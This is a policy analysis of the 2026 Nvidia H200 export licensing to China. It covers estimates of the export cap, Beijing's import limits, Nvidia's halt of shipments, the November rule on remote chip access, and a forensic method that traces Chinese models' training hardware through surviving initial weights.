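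CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* predicted that three million H200s would "at least triple" the AI computing power China could add in a year from domestic chips alone. That is consistent with the paper's most generous assumption about Huawei's production, two million chips worth about 1.3 million H100 equivalents. Under its middle assumption of one million chips, the exports would increase China's additions almost sixfold (this report's calculation).

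McGuire also split the three million equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Each would get 750,000, nearly three times the 275,000 H200-equivalents in xAI's Colossus, the largest data centre when he wrote. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply that a year later Colossus 2, by then the largest American site, had about 1.2 million H100e, so each Chinese company would have had roughly two-thirds as much.

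Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legal H200s would make up about 60% of it and Huawei's Ascends about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad for front companies. The H200 share works out to about 440,000 chips if a B300 counts as 2.3 H200s, as it does in FP8, or about 730,000 if it counts as 3.8, a ratio some analysts use to account for the B300's FP4 support.

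### How many chips the cap allows

Washington could not license three million H200s under its own January 2026 rule, which caps exports to China at half of American sales. Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so analysts had to estimate the American total. Several of them relied on CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, which works like this:

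1. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. The H200 reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024, so CNAS took two million of the total to be H200s.
2. The United States had 74.4% of the world's AI computing power in early 2025, and other countries except China had 11.5%. America's share outside China was therefore about 85%, which makes 1.7 million American H200s.
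3. Half of that is 850,000. AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, adds about 40,000 H200-equivalents, for a total of 890,000.

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) assumes an American share of 75% and calculates a limit of about 787,500 H200s. It says the true limit for both chips could be as high as one million, because Epoch AI's data may have missed some sales. CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* also gives a limit of one million, because it counts all two million H200s as American purchases.

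These estimates are fairly close, but the sources disagree widely about when the sales took place. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), bases its estimate of 890,000 on American sales of a little under two million "last year". That sales figure cannot be right for 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP) had estimated that Nvidia made only 160,000 H100s and H200s that year. IFP later cited sales of 127,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and 23,000 in the fourth, down from a peak of 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024.

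The mistake doesn't change the cap, because the rule counts sales since the chip's launch. If the rule had counted only 2025 sales, the cap would have been about 60,000 chips, calculated from the institute's production figure.

The timing affects how fast the cap can grow. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* expected it to rise by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, which would require Americans to buy 300,000 a quarter. At the sales rate of late 2025, the cap would rise by fewer than 12,000 a quarter. CNAS and IFP both assumed it would barely rise.

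The allowance could be much larger if Washington licensed every chip that meets the rule's technical limits, including the H100. CNAS put that total at 2.3 million H200-equivalents. Analysts mostly ignored this possibility because the tariff that came with the rule covers only the H200 and the MI325X. The administration can also change the rule at any time. CFR calculated that the same formula, applied to Nvidia's GB300 a year later, could allow exports of 2.5 million of those chips, or about 5.7 million H100e (arithmetic).

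Nvidia could have filled most of the allowance from stock. It reportedly had 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more by early March 2026. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million, so the allowance would have limited exports if Beijing had let the chips in. In November 2026, about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

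### The same chips against a stock and a flow

The table compares each volume with three baselines: the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China, and two estimates of China's 2026 chip production. CNAS expected all Chinese chipmakers together to produce 390,000 H200-equivalents. Epoch AI later expected Huawei alone to produce 880,000 H100e. The ratios are calculated from these figures.

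| Forecast | Volume (H100e) | Share of stock inside China | Multiple of domestic output (CNAS) | Multiple of Huawei's output (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald | 440,000–730,000 | 24–40% | 1.1–1.9 | 0.5–0.8 |
| IFP, low estimate of the cap | 787,500 | 43% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| CNAS and IAPS, cap | 890,000 | 49% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| CFR, cap | 1 million | 55% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| McGuire, no cap | 3 million | 165% | 7.7 | 3.4 |

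IAPS wrote that exports at the cap of 890,000 chips would raise China's "total processing power" by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. That baseline must be one year's domestic production rather than China's total stock, because 890,000 is 250% of only 356,000 chips, a small fraction of what China already had. CFR also gives a figure of 250%, for one million chips, and says more clearly that it is relative to computing power installed in 2026. The same exports would increase the total stock by about half.

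The 250% figure also depends on a low estimate of Chinese production. CNAS averaged SemiAnalysis's forecast of 300,000 Ascend 910Cs with Bloomberg's forecast of 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a planned successor. The SemiAnalysis forecast assumed a memory shortage that Huawei partly overcame. Using Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 instead, exports at the cap would equal about 100% of Huawei's output. Nvidia's 2026 output would be 13 times Huawei's output and the exports combined, compared with 26 times Huawei's output alone (our arithmetic).

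The allowance is also a one-off, unlike chip production, which continues each year. China could use up the 890,000 chips and then receive very few more, because Americans had nearly stopped buying H200s. IAPS described about the same volume as two years of Chinese chip production, which is a better comparison for a one-off purchase, although the production range it cites implies one and a half to four years. CNAS noted that if exports stayed fixed while American computing power kept tripling each year, the American lead would widen again.

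Comparisons with a single American company or data centre go out of date even faster. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as much computing power as the Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026. By November, Colossus 2 had about four times as much. CNAS said the cap would allow exports with nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but IFP used an estimate of OpenAI's total that was about twice as high.

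The total stock of chips is usually the better baseline for training, because developers can use last year's chips alongside this year's. But much of China's stock consists of H20s and older Ascends, which are poor at training or hard to combine in one cluster. Hundreds of thousands of identical H200s could therefore matter more to frontier training than the 49% figure suggests, unless buyers used most of them for inference.

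### What American buyers would lose

Making H200s for China could also slow the growth of American computing power, despite the rule's condition on American supply. IFP examined this risk separately for chips Nvidia already had and for new production.

The paper found only weak evidence that selling existing stock to China would hurt American buyers. American online sellers charged $30,000 to $34,000 a chip, so some small American buyers might have wanted the Chinese price of $27,000. Large buyers reportedly paid as little as $17,000 to $19,000 and would have had no reason to want it.

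Newly made H200s would compete with B200s for memory, because both chips use the same type of memory stack and the big memory makers had sold out for 2026. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so each new H200 could mean 0.75 fewer B200s for America. In FP8, 0.75 of a B200 performs about 3,375 trillion operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H200. In that case, America would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

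Nvidia's decisions support the idea that the chips compete. In early March 2026, while waiting for Beijing's approval, it stopped making H200s and moved the capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin. It restarted H200 production later that month. The 1.7 figure is still an upper limit, because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase supply at all and that nothing else limits B200 production.

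Even at that limit, the loss is small compared with Nvidia's total output. If Nvidia had supplied the 890,000 chips from 700,000 in stock and 190,000 new ones, America would have lost about 320,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship in 2026. If all 890,000 had been new, the loss would have been about 1.5 million H100e, or 6.6% (arithmetic). Buyers waiting for Blackwells would notice a loss of that size, but most of the change in the ratio between the two countries' computing power would still come from China's gain.

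The supply condition could matter more as a legal limit. CFR judged that a faithful reading of the rule would probably block most or all exports. On IFP's evidence, the rule would block exports of newly made chips but might let Nvidia sell those already in stock, which would lower the effective cap to around 700,000. It is doubtful that officials could apply the rule strictly. IAPS pointed out that an American customer might complain about a late order, but a chip factory's operator has no reason to report how it divides capacity.

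### Would the sales hold Huawei back?

All these forecasts assume that an H200 adds to the computing power China would otherwise have. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the fuller case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. It argues that without Nvidia in the market, Huawei gets customers it could not have won in open competition and uses their money to develop better chips. Developers who leave CUDA, Nvidia's software, also have to rewrite their code and may never return. If this is right, a ban would reduce China's computing power now but increase it later.

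The Institute for Progress answered that Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so H200s would add to its output instead of replacing it. The evidence for 2026 mostly supports this. Memory supply limited Huawei's production, as Patel and colleagues had predicted, and extra orders would not have increased that supply. Chinese demand was so far above the supply of chips that Huawei could have sold every Ascend it made even if several hundred thousand H200s had arrived.

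H200 sales could still have cost Huawei money. Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Exports at the cap would have been worth about twice that, or $24 billion at $27,000 a chip (arithmetic). Huawei had no spare chips to sell, so most of that money could not have gone to it anyway. But buyers with an alternative would have resisted Huawei's price increases, leaving it less profit to invest.

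Whether less profit would mean fewer chips in 2028 depends on what limits Huawei's production. ITIF's argument has merit if the limit is money, but if it is the manufacturing equipment that China cannot import, extra revenue would raise output only slowly. Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. ITIF also says that Beijing is putting tens of billions more into the chip industry, so the state could replace at least some of the lost revenue.

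Beijing's purchasing rules further weaken ITIF's argument. CNAS cites reports that officials told companies not to buy H200s "unless necessary". *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes reports that Beijing tied some import approvals to minimum purchases of domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Tom's Hardware reported that officials were pushing domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand (*Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

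If the domestic share is 70% and officials count computing power, Huawei's 880,000 H100e would allow imports of about 380,000 H200s. If they count chips, Huawei's 1.5 million chips would allow about 640,000. Both calculated figures are below Washington's cap. Under such a quota, H200 imports also can't take customers from Huawei, because a company has to buy Ascends to get H200s.

ITIF mentions Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers. It notes that China barred the H20 in September 2025, soon after Trump had allowed its export again, and concludes that the American ban had been doing what Beijing wanted. But the same episode shows that lifting a ban does not bring the customers back. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's study of the Chinese debate, found a widespread view that imported chips are useful but leave China dependent on a supply that Washington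 can cut off.

A stronger argument against a complete ban is that it might push Huawei's chips towards developers like DeepSeek, whose engineers are better than a government office's at improving the chips' software. The Institute for Progress replied that Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei while DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips, and that better software would be of little use without more chips to run it on. The second point is true for the next few years, but the better software would still be useful after the chip shortage ended. Nobody in the H200 debate produced a good estimate of how much the improvement would be worth.

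ITIF's other arguments are weaker. It wrote that China had surplus computing capacity and about a quarter of the world's total. Chinese owners hold just over 5% in Epoch AI's count of AI chips, so ITIF was probably counting data centres of every kind. A surplus is also hard to reconcile with China's shortage of chips to rent. ITIF also argued that Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking large numbers of them, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 system. But McGuire calculated that Huawei could build only about 600 of these systems by 2027, even on his most generous production assumptions.

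H200s are more likely to replace other Nvidia chips than Ascends. A company that can buy them legally has less reason to pay a smuggler, and Phillips-Robins expected that sales in the low hundreds of thousands would largely replace chips that Chinese developers would have smuggled or rented anyway. ChinaTalk estimated that about 312,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025. If smuggling would otherwise continue at that rate and legal H200s replaced all of it, exports at the cap would add about 580,000 H100e instead of 890,000. Some smuggling would surely continue, because Blackwells are better chips and would still be illegal.

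Rented chips could offset more, since Chinese companies were using about a million H100e abroad. Tang and Tran expected some companies to give up foreign clouds if they could own H200s, which are less exposed to sudden changes in American policy. They also expected tighter rules on foreign clouds to push companies towards buying whatever chips they could get.

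## What was approved, shipped and refused in 2026

Nvidia probably sold Chinese companies no more than about 130,000 H200s under licence in 2026. That is roughly a seventh of the Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington approved for them. American licensing was slow, but Beijing limited sales more by keeping most of the chips out, even though Chinese companies had asked for them.

### Ten approved buyers and no deliveries

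In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese clients that it hoped to deliver the first H200s before the Lunar New Year in mid-February 2026. According to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), Nvidia planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock and to open orders for newly made ones in the second quarter. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million. But Beijing had not yet approved any purchases, and one source told Reuters that the plan depended on Beijing's approval.

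Meanwhile, two Chinese government bodies had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and why. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that officials were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips.

In January Beijing seemed to relent, agreeing to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to a Reuters report summarised in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. ETO puts the number at 400,000, for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but says these customers had not yet placed purchase orders under the approvals. The two million "orders" were therefore probably closer to requests than to binding contracts. In early February the US State Department caused further delay by pressing for tighter conditions and a security review before any licences went out.

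By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November, summarised in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved number is close to 890,000, CNAS's estimate of the most that the January rule would allow. This could be a coincidence, because the data include Chinese-owned companies in other countries, while the rule's cap applies only to shipments to China and Macau.

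Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports approvals for 272,000 chips across four large companies: Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, while the other three were approved for everything they requested. Approvals for other companies, such as ByteDance, presumably make up the remaining 608,000.

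Reuters had reported in May that Washington had approved ten buyers, including JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn, for up to 75,000 chips each. Tencent's 150,000 exceeds that limit. The limit may have applied to each legal entity, since the Associated Press notes that Tencent's figure includes its subsidiaries.

None of the ten had received a chip when Trump left Beijing on 15 May after a summit with Xi Jinping, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). The companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Engadget, again citing Reuters, says changes on the American side had prompted the guidance, but it was unclear what they were.

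### The first deliveries

In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training, according to a report by The Information cited by CNA. The Information also reported that the total might be below 200,000 and that Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

Most forecasters had to guess how many of the chips would go to frontier training. Under the condition in Beijing's policy, nearly all of them would, but officials probably could not check what a company was running on its chips from week to week.

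Sales began at about that time. Business Today reports that H200s for China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, when Beijing first allowed purchases, and about 2.2% in the following quarter. In August the market research firm TrendForce checked with suppliers and still found shipments into China "highly uncertain" (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026).

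By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, one source told Reuters in an article carried by CNA. Other sources described small shipments through intermediaries and indirect routes. But about 600,000 more H200s were still in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to bring them in.

Ten thousand H200s are still a useful training cluster. If DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours is right, they could repeat the final training run of its late-2024 model, V3, in about 12 days (2.8 million chip-hours ÷ 10,000 chips = 280 hours). Alibaba's full request of 950,000 would have provided 95 times as many chips.

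### The November rule on foreign data centres

Chinese companies that couldn't buy Blackwells had been renting them abroad. Since 2023, American rules had required a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The Commerce Department repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, as Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. The department had advised cloud companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

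On 15 November the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule against this practice. The text became public the next day, and the rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, the measure used in the earlier chip rules.

The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). About 330 B300s would reach it in FP8, or 220 in FP4. Tencent's reported contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan is about 45 times the threshold (own calculation).

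National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes several provisions that make the rule harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share work count together, so an operator can't escape the rule by splitting a cluster between sites.
- An operator that takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived needs authorisation at that point.
- Operators who already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
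- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the user has an American parent company.

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for a user. Officials review applications case by case, so the effect on Chinese developers depends on how many licences officials grant.

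The legal basis for prohibiting these rentals may be vulnerable. BIS had supported a bill in Congress that would have given it authority over remote access, apparently because it assumed it needed new legislation. It now argues that its 2023 rules already prohibited the rentals. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that this will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. An operator that challenged the rule in court could quote BIS's own earlier advice.

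The announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. It is odd for a Commerce bureau to say this about its own rule, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign of disagreement within the government. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured chip sales to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish.

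### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. She added that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

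Nvidia still had American permission. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that shipments had stopped despite prior approvals, and the January rule remained in force. Beijing's import limits would have been reason enough to stop, but they had been in place all year.

On the day of Kress's statement, Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls. The timing suggests that politics in Washington also played a part.

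Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the data-centre rule took effect. They announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures earlier that week. An obvious option was to let China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later in November.

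Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and could accept a complete stop, although China would then make its own. Bessent said the same day that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. A Chinese company could therefore still hold a valid American approval for H200s that Nvidia would not ship. Congress may yet push for stricter rules. The House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, to testify in early December, and Huang was due to brief three House committees on 1 December.

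### Why $2.4 billion doesn't cover 600,000 chips

The reported numbers describe different stages between a request and a delivery:

| Stage | Chips | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested from Washington (Nvidia and AMD) | over 3.4 million | by 11 May | Associated Press |
| Approved by Washington (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,868 | by 11 May | Associated Press |
| Beijing's reported limit | under 200,000 | July | CNA |
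| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | early November | CNA |
| Sold, at $27,000 a chip | about 89,000 | quarter to 25 October | arithmetic from The Straits Times |
| Received by several internet companies | about 10,000 each | by early November | CNA |

Revenue of $2.4 billion would correspond to about 89,000 H200s at the $27,000 per chip that Nvidia reportedly asked in December 2025. It would correspond to 600,000 chips only if Nvidia had sold them for $4,000 each.

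The simplest explanation is that Nvidia had not sold most of the chips that were in Hong Kong. A company normally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, and a customer without an import permit has good reason not to. The chips, worth about $16 billion at the asking price, would then still be part of Nvidia's inventory.

Server makers or distributors could own some of the chips, but if they had bought hundreds of thousands, the sales would appear in Nvidia's revenue. A large sale after 25 October is also unlikely, because Nvidia left licensed Hopper products out of its forecast for the new quarter.

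Nvidia had enough H200s to cover both the 600,000 for Hong Kong and the 130,000 for sales to China. It reportedly had roughly 950,000 in stock or made by early March, which leaves about 220,000 for everyone else.

However, Nvidia's spokesperson described "limited shipments" under the H200 programme, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 600,000 chips for Hong Kong. Nvidia would have needed licences to send the chips there because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes. Nvidia was facing questions from Congress and had an interest in making the programme sound small. The two anonymous people behind the 600,000 figure may also have been wrong. Customs records could help settle this, because the chips should have passed through the United States and incurred a 25% tariff, or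 about $4 billion on 600,000 chips at the asking price.

The figure of 89,000 chips sold is uncertain. Financial Express (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, which might include some H20s or complete servers, in which case Nvidia sold fewer H200s. If Chinese buyers paid $17,000 to $19,000 per chip, as large American customers reportedly did, the number rises to between 126,000 and 141,000.

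Sales in the quarter to July were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, which was $107.6 billion in the October quarter and presumably no higher in July. At the asking price, that adds at most another 40,000 chips, bringing the total to about 130,000. Reuters' account of deliveries suggests a lower number. If "several" companies means three to six, they received 30,000 to 60,000 chips between them. The rest may have gone to smaller buyers, or some may still be in Hong Kong.

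Between 30,000 and 130,000 H200s would add 2 to 7% to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted in China in April. Exports at the US government's cap would have added about 50%.

### Why Beijing refused chips its companies wanted

In 2025, Beijing had already told Nvidia's Chinese customers to stop buying H20s. Nvidia had promised them about 700,000 of the chips, which then sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

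Support for Chinese chipmakers is the best-documented reason. ETO's study of the Chinese debate found that many writers feared imports would deprive domestic chips of the large deployments and customer feedback they need to improve. Beijing has offered the industry as much as $70 billion in subsidies. Its condition that H200s be used for training also fits this aim. Chinese companies use most of their chips for inference, so the condition reserves the larger market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, while allowing H200s for training, where Huawei's Ascend chips are weakest.

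Keeping H200s out of China did little for Huawei's sales in 2026, when its chips sold out anyway. The policy makes more sense as a way to get Chinese developers to move their software to Huawei's Ascend chips. A *People's Daily* interview that ETO cites warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock customers in. Other writers pointed to the sudden American ban on the H20 in April 2025, and *Economic Daily* argued that a temporary loosening could not restore trust. Nvidia's unexplained halt in November is the kind of interruption that worried them.

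Chinese officials have also expressed concern about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. Engadget links this to their detour through American territory, where someone could in principle tamper with them. The Decoder mentions earlier reports that the United States was adding tracking devices to AI hardware bound for China. This is a serious concern for military or government systems, but it doesn't explain Beijing's policy very well, because an H200 that was too risky for serving ByteDance's customers would hardly be safe for training its best models.

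Beijing might also have held the chips back to bargain for Blackwells or easier conditions, but the evidence for this is thin. When Xi visited Washington in September, neither government's summary of the talks mentioned export controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found the omission strange because Xi had regularly raised the controls with President Biden. Chan attributed it to growing confidence in Chinese chips. A government using 600,000 chips as leverage would presumably have asked for something in return, although it could have done so in private.

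That confidence has some basis in market share. The Korea Times cites a TrendForce projection that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. But Huawei's share grows partly because of Beijing's refusals, so the growth does not show that Chinese companies preferred its Ascend chips.

### What Chinese companies say about the shortage

Tencent president Martin Lau said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Lau would like Washington to soften the rule, and a setback for "everyone" is less embarrassing than one for Tencent alone. But telling investors that Tencent will have less computing power than planned isn't in his interest, which makes the statement more credible. The statement doesn't indicate how large the setback is.

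Lau was also talking about chips rented abroad, not H200s. Tencent had American approval for 150,000 H200s, and nothing suggests that Beijing let in more than a small part of them. Chinese executives can criticize Washington's restrictions more safely than Beijing's, so their public statements probably understate the harm from Beijing's import limits.

McGuire noted that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint. DeepSeek also has reasons to say so, because a chip shortage is a convenient explanation for any gap with American developers, and complaining might win it a larger share of the H200s that Beijing lets in. Its spending plans are stronger evidence. DeepSeek planned to install 160,000 Huawei Ascends, which are half as fast as H200s on paper and would cost about $6 billion, calculated from the prices Huawei was quoting in September.

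A July 2025 interview in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, cited by ETO, acknowledged that the chips China could then import were too weak to train models with a trillion weights. (ETO writes "H200", but the chip on offer at the time was the H20.) The newspaper argued for better Chinese chips and software instead of more imports. In November 2026 Chinese officials warned Washington that further restrictions would disrupt global supply chains. At the time, their own government was keeping 600,000 permitted chips waiting in Hong Kong.

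The companies' orders suggest that the shortage is real. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, worth over $35 billion at list price. The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission from Washington, and it is probably more useful for inference than for large training runs. Like the H200s, these cards will help only if Beijing allows them in.

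## Which chips trained China's recent models

Chinese developers released a series of strong models in 2026, while Washington still banned Blackwell exports and Beijing let in few H200s. Early accounts of which chips they used came from anonymous sources. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was working with several thousand Blackwells. Smugglers had supposedly installed them in data centres in other countries, waited for an inspection, then taken them apart and shipped them to China (summarised in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). Nvidia called such reports far-fetched (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*). In February 2026, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained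 on Blackwells, which were probably in Inner Mongolia (cited in The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*).

Technical evidence followed in November 2026, when Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. In it, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue used the models' published weights to work out which kind of chip had created them.

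### How weights can identify a chip

Before training starts, software fills a new model with random-looking numbers. A generator calculates them from a single number called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence.

A large model needs billions of these starting values, so PyTorch, the most common training software, divides the work among parallel workers called threads. The number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132 of these units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*.

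The number of threads determines where each random number lands in a table of weights. Kasanmascheff repeats a simplified example from DePue in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 threads fill the table, the first thread's numbers go in positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 threads fill it, the same three numbers go in positions 1, 41 and 81. Real chips run 2,048 threads on each processing unit, and multiplying by the number of units gives 270,336 threads on a Hopper chip and 303,104 on a B300. The same seed therefore fills a large table differently on the two chips.

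Training then overwrites most of the starting values, but some remain. A language model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and if a token never appears in the training text, its row can stay unchanged. Other weights keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

DePue searched for the seed and layout that reproduced the surviving values. He tried about six trillion combinations, enough for some wrong ones to look right by luck. By his calculation, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma, meaning eight standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The best matches for his six main models reached between 49 and 1,385 sigma, so luck is not a realistic explanation. He also tested the settings he found on weights left out of the search.

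### Tests on real chips

DePue then ran the same software on two physical chips, a B300 and an H100. DeepSeek had used the same seed for its V3 model of December 2024 and for V4-Flash, released in April 2026, so the chip was the main difference. The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. The Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that another 16 rows correlated strongly and that training had partly changed the remaining 8. The H100 reproduced none of these rows but reproduced all the surviving starting values of V3, which the B300 could not. When DePue changed the seed by one, the match disappeared. He also used a rented GB200 to reproduce all 13 preserved rows he tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

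The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue could have looked up those answers beforehand, but there was little room to adjust a result because a seed either reproduces the weights or doesn't.

An AMD chip could in principle leave the same pattern. DePue reproduced the Blackwell layout on an MI300X, which has 304 processing units, by making only 148 or 152 of them available. He ruled out AMD for V4-Flash because the MI300X produced slightly different values, but he says only that AMD is very unlikely for the other five models. A developer would have little reason to restrict its chips that way, and the MI300X is also under American export controls.

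The results have little outside confirmation so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked them, but he does not name the researchers. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI của Trung Quốc* cites an analysis from 14 November that found data for only five models in the public code, and none for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. At that point no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Anyone with the weights and a rented B300 could repeat the V4-Flash test, so an error there would probably be found soon.

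### Six models that match Blackwell

| Developer | Latest earlier model that matches Hopper | Models that match Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026, B200 or B300); V4-Pro (April 2026, GB200 or GB300) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026), both GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026, B200 or B300) |
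| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026, GB200 or GB300) |

The six models probably come from five training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training.

Other developers had apparently not switched from Hopper. The newest Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun models that DePue could analyze all match the Hopper pattern. The H100, H800 and H200 leave the same pattern, so the method cannot show whether anyone trained on legally exported H200s. Most of the models came out too early to have been trained on those chips, since licensed sales only began around July.

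A model that matches Hoppers may still have been trained later on Blackwells, because its starting values will match the old chips even if the developer keeps improving it on new ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, posted six weeks before K3, consists mostly of weights from the company's Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. The method also can't be used on models whose weights the developer keeps private. Chinese developers could therefore have used Blackwells for more than six models.

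The opposite error is also possible, because a developer could create the starting weights on a Blackwell and train on something else. That would be odd for a large model, since the training program normally creates the weights too, on the same chips. But a long training run has several stages, which can use different hardware. Nvidia's technical report on its Nemotron-3 Ultra names the GB200 for only one phase of training, and DePue's method matches that model to the GB200 group.

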